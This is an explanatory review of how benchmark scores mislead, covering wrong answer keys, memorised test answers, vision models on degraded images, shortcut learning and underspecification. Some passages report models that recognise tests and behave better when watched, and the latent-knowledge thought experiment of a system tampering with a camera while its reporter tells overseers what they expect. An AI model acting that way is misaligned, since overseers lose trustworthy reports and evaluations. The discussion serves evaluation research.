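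In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven language benchmarks and flagged questions that stronger models got "wrong" more often than weaker ones. The answer key was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, although another AI model made most of those judgements. One reward model, a system trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. These mistakes raised its score. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

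### Do the mistakes cluster among hard cases?

The answers to hard questions matter most when testers compare strong systems. In a simple mathematical model from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question best separates the leading systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. Once every system gets the easy questions right, the ranking depends on the few hard questions left.

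Questions with a wrong answer key tend to end up among the ones a system is marked as failing, even if such questions are rare. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions. Those errors can account for at most 10 of a weak system's 300 failures, but they may account for 10 of a strong system's 15.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, using the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Of those with a settled new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These figures imply that the group contained roughly a fifth of all the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were clear hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures with a single labelled object that none of the classifiers could name.

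Some published benchmarks consist of images that earlier models failed to classify. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct answer in the answer key. By contrast, Guo estimates that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, no worse than in ImageNet itself, perhaps because people picked out clear pictures of single objects from those the models had failed on. The estimate comes from one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

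Some images remain hard after bad labels are removed. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to two separate relabelling projects, showed only the labelled class. After this filtering, the accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to 44%, which is still poor.

Correcting an answer key can remove credit as well as add it, so the score does not always rise. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, Guo accepted only answers that the new annotators had found in the picture. The best model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit on 26% of the answers originally marked wrong, but lost credit on 13% of those originally marked right, where it had matched a wrong label.

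Audits of language benchmarks have found even higher rates of faulty questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not resolve the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but they saw answers from leading AI models, so some of the gain may reflect corrections biased towards such models' answers.

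In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a hidden set of software tests that checks whether the system's code works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of OpenAI's models did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the instructions never mentioned. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

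OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the total.

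Models can all fail a question even when its answer key is correct. *Pre-Flight* (2026), a benchmark of 300 aviation questions, found two wrong keys among its most-failed questions, and all but one of the models got these right once the keys were corrected. But eight of the nine questions that no model had answered correctly were about American regulations, which suggests a gap in the models' knowledge. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all failed the same 107 medical questions. At least one of these refers to a figure that is not in the dataset, but no clinician had reviewed them, so the number of wrong keys is unknown.

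Checking only the failures creates a verification bias. *Jais 3* (2026) notes, about an audit of Arabic benchmarks, that this approach misses faulty questions that all the models get "right". If testers correct only the mistakes that count against a system, its score can only go up. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the successes.

### Systems that recognise the test

Even a test with sound questions and a sound answer key can give a misleading score if the system has seen the answers. To test what three models remembered about problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had another model question them over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem and its solution from the problem's ID number alone.

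This kind of questioning shows that a model can recall an answer, but not how much recall contributed to its score. There is some evidence that it did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

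Suppose a system remembers the answers to 20% of the hard cases in a test and gets 60% of the others right. It will score 68% on the test (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%) but 60% on new hard cases.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the case before. An invented company with three employees and an obvious temptation to commit fraud may resemble the many tests described in its training data. This matters most when testers want to know how a model will behave, since it may behave better when it appears to be observed.

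Suppose a model acts improperly in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 1%, while the rate in use may be close to 10%. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 1% more precise. A low rate of misconduct in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) is therefore weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested.

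A model cannot have memorized the answers to new, unpublished cases, but those cases can still look like tests. The Houston forensic laboratory addressed the same problem with its staff by hiding staged cases among their ordinary work. Similarly, testers can build cases from records of real use and check whether the model behaves differently when they remove details that might mark a case as a test.

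## How do AI systems do on degraded and unfamiliar images?

Researchers have more evidence about hard images than about most other hard cases, because they can blur or darken a photograph and keep its label. In 2018, networks that beat people on clean photographs lost more accuracy than people did when researchers added noise. Models have since improved quickly at handling blur, noise and odd angles, but they still miss small details, and some give confident answers about things they cannot make out.

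### From ImageNet-C to minimum viewing time

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019. They corrupted ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

The main score compares a network with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. For each corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) for the network ÷ Σ E(c, s) for AlexNet,

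where E(c, s) is the share of photographs misclassified at strength s, and each sum runs over the five strengths. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. If a network misclassifies 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 60% of photographs as the blur gets stronger, its errors add up to 225. If AlexNet's add up to 375, the network's corruption error for blur is 60%.

A network can get a lower score simply by being better at recognising objects, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure, which first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs. If the new network gets 10% of the clean photographs wrong and AlexNet gets 40% wrong, then blur has added 175 points of error to each of them (225 − 50 and 375 − 200), and the new network is more accurate but no more robust to blur. Real networks showed much the same pattern. Relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet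 and ResNet, a far more accurate design from 2015, which suggested that progress on clean photographs did not improve robustness.

In *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019) asked 207 people and a network whether scenes were indoors or outdoors. They used 200 scenes in 35 versions each, from intact to heavily blurred, noisy or scrambled. The network was about as accurate as people on intact scenes but lost more accuracy on degraded ones, though it stayed well above chance on many of them. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar pattern with objects in 2018, but by 2021 they reported that newer networks could outperform people on distorted images.

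That conclusion may have depended on which distortions the testers chose. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured corruption by how much visual information an image has lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian blur covered only 56.4% of that scale, mostly the middle. Shen and colleagues sampled the whole of it for 14 corruptions and recruited 7,718 people online, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They scored each network with the index

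1 − (people's average lead over the network) ÷ (people's average accuracy),

where both averages run over the full scale and the lead counts as zero wherever the network is ahead. If people average 70% and their lead averages 14 points, the index is 0.8. No network matched people over the full range in both accuracy and consistency, which here means giving the same answer before and after the corruption. A few did slightly better than people at particular levels. The gap was larger than earlier tests had suggested.

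ObjectNet, which a group at MIT released in 2019, tests unfamiliar images instead of degraded ones. The researchers asked people to photograph household objects at home, in specified rooms and positions and from specified viewpoints, so a chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. The photographers knew what each object was, so the correct labels were known. Leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Researchers took this as a sign that typical backgrounds and poses had been helping the networks. According to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), many developers then adopted ObjectNet, and their models improved.

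The same account describes the group's next project, which measured how hard each image is for people. The measure was minimum viewing time, or how long a person needs to see an image before identifying it correctly. In over 200,000 trials, participants saw an image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and chose from 50 possible objects. Most images in existing tests, including ObjectNet, were easy. Larger models had improved considerably on the easy images but less on the hard ones, so the group concluded that standard scores had exaggerated progress. Simon Kornblith, a researcher at Anthropic who was not involved, pointed out that the best systems were still only a bit worse than people on the harder images.

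For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 computer models of objects upright and at odd angles, and offered two possible names for each picture. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. The best of five specialised vision networks got 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to the human score.

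The test was somewhat unfair to the networks. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the best specialised network reached 82%, still well short of people. People lost much of their advantage when they saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, which suggests that they need extra time to work out an unusual view.

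### Current models on corrupted images

Most recent tests use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on ImageNet classification. GPT-4o classified 77.2% of clean images correctly and 62.5% of images corrupted as in ImageNet-C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 62.9% to 40.8%. Ramachandran and colleagues call the models resilient, which seems generous for losses of 15 to 22 percentage points. However, OpenCLIP, an image-matching model trained on captioned pictures, lost 17 points, so the vision-language models were not unusually fragile. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels make the absolute scores unreliable but probably affect the size of the losses less.

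Those models are now several generations old. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on transcribing 170 diagrams. It transcribed 167 exactly when they were clean and 167 under the stronger of two levels of blur. JPEG compression did more harm, with 153 right at quality 30 and 160 at quality 10, the heavier compression. Only the drop to 153 is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A second run on the clean diagrams gave 170 out of 170, so a difference of two or three diagrams means very little.

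Image damage that looks slight to a person can seriously impair a model's performance. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 models with publicly available weights on 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. On MMBench, a general test of questions about images, the strongest darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The mildest "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels to give an effect like frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3, and some resizing and warping operations lowered them by up to 34. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because these models read an image as a grid of small patches. Darkening leaves the contents of each patch in place, while warping moves them.

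They also checked how much the models needed the pictures at all. Visual gain is a model's accuracy with clean images minus its accuracy with no image. Dividing the loss from a corruption by the visual gain gives the share of the picture's benefit that the corruption destroyed:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with no image).

On MMBench, the visual gain (the increase in score from having the pictures) averaged 46.7 points, and the worst resizing operation removed 65.6% of it. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the gain was only 11.9 points. One small model did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones. This is probably noise, since the sample had 532 questions and the model gained only 7 points from having the pictures.

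Testing with large images can make a model look more robust than it is. Some models shrink every image to a fixed width of 224 or 336 pixels. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that shrinking a large photograph removes most of the blur or noise a tester has added, so the model receives an almost clean image. The paper recommends reporting the strength of the blur in pixels of the image the model receives.

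Results also depend on how the tester darkens a picture. A camera in a dim room records more noise relative to the light, and lowering the brightness of a finished photograph doesn't reproduce this. *DarkQA* (2025) simulates darkness in the raw sensor data and adds noise before converting the data into an ordinary picture. It also compares the resulting pictures with real pairs of bright and dark photographs. A program generated the answers to its 9,400 questions. Current models struggled in these conditions, which is a reason not to give much weight to the drop of only 1.6 points from darkening in VLM-RobustBench.

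Larger models are not necessarily more robust. *BRUCE* (2026) tested models on increasingly corrupted scientific images, and the two most robust had 8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that robustness varied more by model family than by size.

Real photographs with fine detail remain difficult even for the strongest models. *MarrBench* (2026) tested ten models on classic vision tasks, such as outlining objects and finding defects. All ten did worse on tasks with real images than on tasks with computer-generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.8 out of 100 on the computer-generated images and 40.8 on the real ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.4 and 25.4. The two sets contain different tasks, so the realism of the images may not explain the whole gap. On one picture of a circuit board, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked an obvious solder fault but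 missed a thin faulty trace, while Gemini found both.

At least one model has closed the gap on unusual poses, and a good model can now read a diagram despite moderate blur. Fine detail and warped or resized images still cause errors. The evidence is uneven, because the broadest tests of corruption cover small, publicly available models, and the tests of leading models cover only a few conditions.

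### Does the model know what it cannot see?

A model's score can hold up under blur because the model never relied on the details the blur removed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gradually blurred images from 12 benchmarks and tracked three small models' answers. On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, close to guessing. But many individual answers never changed, even when the blur was too strong for anyone to make out an outline. On the questions the study classed as insensitive to blur, accuracy stayed at 93.3%.

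Across the benchmarks, LLaVA-7B lost 12.4 points and Qwen-7B lost 28.4. LLaVA-7B may look better on a robustness chart just because it relied less on the images. A tester can check for this by running the questions with no image, as Saxena and colleagues did, and by including pairs of images that look alike but have different answers.

When a model cannot make out the detail it needs to answer a question, the best response is to say so. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looked at questions that a model got right when it received a photograph cut into tiles, but not when it received it whole. The photograph therefore contained the answer, and the model had most likely lost the detail by processing the whole picture at once. Claude Haiku replied that it could not tell in 53% of these cases, Claude Sonnet in 49%, Gemini Flash-Lite in 52% and Gemini Flash in 57%.

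The Claude models usually gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Haiku gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 70 or more out of 100 in only 9% of cases, and Sonnet did so in 5%. The Gemini models did so in 48% and 43% of cases, and all of their wrong answers were this confident. A user who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would catch most of Claude's mistakes here but none of Gemini's.

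This may not be a general flaw in Gemini. When asked to read a printed code that was too small, the Gemini models claimed to have read it, or expressed high confidence, at most 14% of the time. The researchers think the problem comes from multiple-choice questions, which always include a plausible guess. Some of the cases are also due to chance, since answers sometimes changed the other way, from right on the whole photograph to wrong on the tiles.

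### Teaching models to group images as people do

Some researchers have tried to improve robustness by changing how a model organises images. A vision model represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar images should be close together. Google DeepMind researchers found that this space often lacks the broad categories people use. In one model, lizards were close to some plants, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

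In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this. They started from THINGS, a dataset of people's choices of the odd one out among three images. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that THINGS has millions of judgements but only a few thousand images. Models trained directly on it memorise those images and lose other skills.

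The researchers therefore began by training a small add-on to a strong vision model to predict human choices, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting "teacher" matched those choices 61.7% of the time, close to the estimated ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement among people. It then assigned a probability to every possible choice for millions of triplets of ImageNet pictures, which preserved its uncertainty. Finally, the researchers trained other models, the "students", to give similar probabilities.

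The students became more accurate on all four BREEDS tests, where the test images come from different subgroups than the training images, such as different breeds of dog. Every model also improved on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify, with accuracy gains of up to 9.5 percentage points. The paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement for a model called CapPa. If both figures describe CapPa, its accuracy rose from about 16% to about 25%.

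The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. In the broadest comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. That could help decide when a system should pass a case to a person. But these tests concern similarity judgements and unfamiliar images, so they don't establish that the same training helps with blur, noise or darkness.

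### Detectors of AI-generated images

Software that tells AI-generated images from real photographs can score well on one set of images and much worse on another. Its answers are easy to check because the tester knows where each image came from. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, collected 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They sent each one through messaging and social media platforms two to six times, which compresses and often shrinks it. They also made "re-digitised" copies by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or projection. They tested 17 detectors, 10 vision-language models and 192 people.

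The table gives the percentage of images that some AI systems judged correctly. The figures for people cover only everyday scenes and are based on a smaller set of images.

| | AI images: original | Shared online | Re-digitised | Real images: original | Shared online | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94 | 93 | 64 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| DIRE | 90 | 90 | 1 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| SAFE | 98 | 1 | 2 | 88 | 99 | 99 |
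| AIDE | 79 | 75 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 79 | 69 | 93 | 90 | 77 |
| People | 65 | 47 | 42 | 82 | 72 | 84 |

SAFE was the best of these detectors at spotting AI images before they were shared online, but after sharing it labelled almost every image real. It therefore got 99% of the real photographs right, but its accuracy across real and AI images was 50%, the same as chance. A tester who used only real photographs would have concluded that sharing improved its accuracy.

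A detector can cope with one kind of image damage and fail on another. DIRE was unaffected when images were shared, but it missed 99% of the AI images after re-digitisation. AIDE had a mediocre score on the originals, and that score barely fell on the damaged images. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of a picture's overall content as well as fine traces, which compression and re-photographing tend to destroy first.

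People did poorly at first but improved after seeing a few labelled examples. The group judging everyday scenes went from 65% to 73% overall, and a second group judging scenes such as wars and disasters went from 55% to 65%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that people learn fast, but the improvement may be partly due to practice, because every participant had already judged 120 images and there was no comparison group without the examples. Written guidance about sharing and re-photographing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on re-digitised images from 73.1% to 78.6%.

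### Poor photographs of the eye

Google tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2019). A panel of international retina specialists settled the correct answers. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's own graders found 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of healthy patients, slightly fewer than the graders' 98%.

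All 25,326 photographs in that study were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the study could not show how the system would perform on poor ones. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied the system in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses often took photographs in rooms they could not fully darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

The system rejected bad images as its designers intended, which is safer than guessing. But nurses then had to retake the photographs or send patients to a specialist at another site, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the image. The earlier accuracy figures did not reflect this extra work and travel. Testing the system on all the photographs from a few ordinary clinic days, and counting rejections separately, would have revealed the problem before the launch.

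### Faces from security cameras

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photographs of people whose identities are already on record. In 2018, the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of roughly 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014. Most of the photographs were police mugshots, in which the person faces the camera in good light. NIST also tested webcam pictures, which produced more errors.

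Police often run face recognition searches on poor images. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search had matched a dim, grainy still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based only on face recognition results.

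Error rates are difficult to estimate from cases like this. An innocent suspect can sometimes show that the match was wrong, but nobody may ever learn who was in the video. Matches that lead nowhere mostly go unchecked. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if the police used it alone. This was a rough impression, not a measurement, but it is far higher than 0.2%.

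Staged searches give firmer answers because the testers know which matches the software should make. For a 2023 report on police use of facial recognition in London and South Wales, Britain's National Physical Laboratory put about 400 volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and had the volunteers walk past live cameras among ordinary pedestrians. At one commonly used setting, the software recognised 89% of them. This test is much more realistic than a search of mugshots, but a purpose-built police camera still gives a better view than an old one above a shop door.

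### Driving in fog and darkness

Some developers hope to use vision-language models in cars. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested these models on questions about driving scenes in rain, fog, snow, darkness and clear daylight. The strongest got about 76% to 78% right. Every model did better on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes. Many questions were about actions such as slowing down or using headlights, and the answer at night is usually yes. A model can get these right by detecting that the scene is dark and answering yes, without identifying anything on the road.

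*WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) tested whether models can outline the object a question refers to, using real photographs taken in bad conditions. Scores measured how closely a model's outline overlapped the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. The best reasoning model scored 40.6 in fog and 28.9 at night, while SAM2, which specialises in outlining objects, scored 82.2 and 74.8. The comparison is not quite equal, because SAM2 is built to outline an object someone has pointed out, while the reasoning models must first work out which object the question means. Even so, it suggests that the pictures still contained much of the information and that the reasoning models failed to use it.

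In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied automatic braking for pedestrians in cars already on the road. Cicchino used police crash reports to compare cars that had the system with similar cars that did not. The system reduced the risk of hitting a pedestrian by about 27% overall, but Cicchino found no evidence that it helped on dark roads without street lighting.

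Buyers could not have learned this from the institute's own ratings, because it had tested pedestrian braking only in daylight. It began testing at night the same year, using a dummy that crossed the road or stood at the roadside, so the correct response was always known. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, 4 earned the top rating, and more than half got the lowest rating or none.

Regulators have run into similar problems with more automated systems. In October 2024, the US road safety agency opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, covering about 2.4 million cars. It cited four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which the cars had entered areas of poor visibility caused by sun glare, fog or dust. Crash reports can show that a system failed, but not how often it fails, because they leave out the times it drove through fog safely. For pedestrian braking,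 the agency has made the hard case part of the test. Under a rule it issued in 2024, nearly all new cars sold in the US from September 2029 must be able to brake for pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight.

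## Why does success on easy cases not guarantee success on hard ones?

Two different rules can give the same answers on every easy case but different answers on hard ones. We then cannot tell from a system's score on easy cases which of the two it has learned, however many cases the test contains.

Suppose a tester has two theories about how a driving system identifies speed limits. It may read the digits on the sign, or it may mostly go by the type of road, answering "50" in towns and "120" on motorways. Either method would give the right answer for nearly all ordinary signs. The theories' predictions differ for cases like foggy roadworks, where the limit is unusual and the digits are hard to make out.

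Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change the tester's mind:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result if it reads the digits ÷ chance of the result if it goes by the road).

Say the tester starts with even odds between the two theories, and a system of either kind would get 99% of easy signs right. The system gets 990 out of 1,000. That result is equally likely under both theories, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay even, as they would after another million easy signs.

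The tester then tries ten hard signs with verified answers. A system that reads the digits would get 90% of such signs right, and one that goes by the road would get 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system reads the digits by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If the system gets nine right and one wrong, the odds become 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1 that it reads the digits. If it gets only five right, the odds are about 165 to 1 that it goes by the road.

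Easy cases can sometimes help. If going by the road gave the right answer for only 98% of easy signs, a score of 990 out of 1,000 would favour the digit-reading theory by about 23 to 1. The ten hard signs are good evidence only if nobody used them to choose the system. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) selected models using validation sets that, in most of its datasets, had two images from each rare group. The scores were much too optimistic, because a long search can turn up a model that gets two images right by luck. Ten cases are better than two, but a developer who tries 100 systems that each have a 50% chance of getting any case right still has a 66% chance of finding at least one that gets nine or more right.

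The example also assumed even odds at the start, and much of the disagreement about whether systems can be trusted on hard cases is about those starting odds. There are at least three reasons to take the wrong rule seriously, and some evidence that it is often less of a problem than people might fear.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass. It then fails to recognise a cow on a beach, and it may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance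 from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

They also built a small example in which every possible rule is easy to see. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by position, and testing it on new pictures made in the same way could not reveal which rule it used. When the researchers changed the positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

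A shortcut can even beat the intended rule on familiar cases. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated objects with a shape and a colour, where shape determined the correct label. A rule based only on shape was right about 85% of the time. When colour agreed with the label in 98% of the training cases, a model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% by relying on colour. When the link between colour and label was reversed, the model got about 14% right, while the shape rule stayed at 85%. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on familiar cases would have wrongly picked the model that relied on colour. The reversal is an extreme test, since real hard cases seldom reverse a clue completely.

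Larger and more varied training sets may not fully solve this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two fairly small vision-language models on images in which common shortcuts fail. As the variety of these images grew, the models got better at unseen images in which other shortcuts fail. But they got worse at ordinary images, perhaps because shortcuts had been raising their scores on those images.

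Shortcuts also occur outside image recognition. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. It still avoided enemies and crossed gaps skilfully, so testing those skills would not have revealed the problem.

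### Models that tie on familiar cases

A shortcut like grass would probably give every model trained on the same photographs much the same weakness. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that weaknesses can also differ between models that developers trained in exactly the same way. Training usually starts from random numbers, and many different models can have the same score on familiar cases. If nothing in the data favours one of these models, chance decides which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues call this "underspecification".

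Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so they were practically indistinguishable. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about ten points apart. A copy's score on clean photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

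A larger model, trained on far more images, was more accurate but had the same problem. Its scores varied by 0.1 points on clean images and by 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

A medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Ten versions, again differing only in their random numbers, varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new type of camera, but sample size does not easily explain the difference. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on each familiar type of camera and clearly different calibration on the new one.

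Testing one version of a system on hard cases may reveal little about how another version would handle them. A developer who retrains a system should repeat the test on hard cases, even if the training data and the score on easy cases have not changed.

### Learning what the labeller would say

Both of these problems can occur even when the training answers are correct. Another problem is that training answers come from people, who make mistakes, so a system may learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true.

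Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would make the video look good by tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so its internal calculations contain information that the video does not.

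The obvious remedy is to train an extra component, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using those internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for situations simple enough to understand, so they train the reporter on these easy questions and hope it will also answer hard ones truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the system's own picture of events into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

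| | The camera shows what happened | Undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | Yes | No |
| A person watching the video | Yes | Yes |
| Direct translator | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes |

If the system's picture of events is accurate, the direct translator always gives the true answer, while the human simulator always gives the answer a person would give. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If the people who label the training cases never make mistakes, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, and training does not directly favor either one.

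If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,900 and is penalised for giving true answers in the other 100. Asking the same people to label harder cases makes this worse, because they will make more mistakes. To tell the reporters apart, a tester needs cases where people watching the video would be wrong, and answers from another source, such as someone opening the vault. The dental software had the same problem when its answer key came from people reading the same X-rays.

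Researchers have looked for ways to favour the direct translator without such answers. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Different events can produce the same video, and only the direct translator's answers would change with the events. But a human simulator could get the reward without being any more truthful, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the events that fit the video.

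None of this shows that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for ways a method could fail, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They consider it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution. The kind of labelling error probably matters too. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that a model may ignore scattered errors, because a simple and correct rule fits almost all the labels, but will tend to learn systematic ones. Some experiments on language models support this. If convincing videos regularly fool labellers, the resulting errors are systematic.

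### When accuracy does carry over

So far, the examples suggest that a score on familiar cases is worth very little. In practice, it often predicts performance on unfamiliar ones quite well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar images and on sets that differed in some way. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line:

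Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

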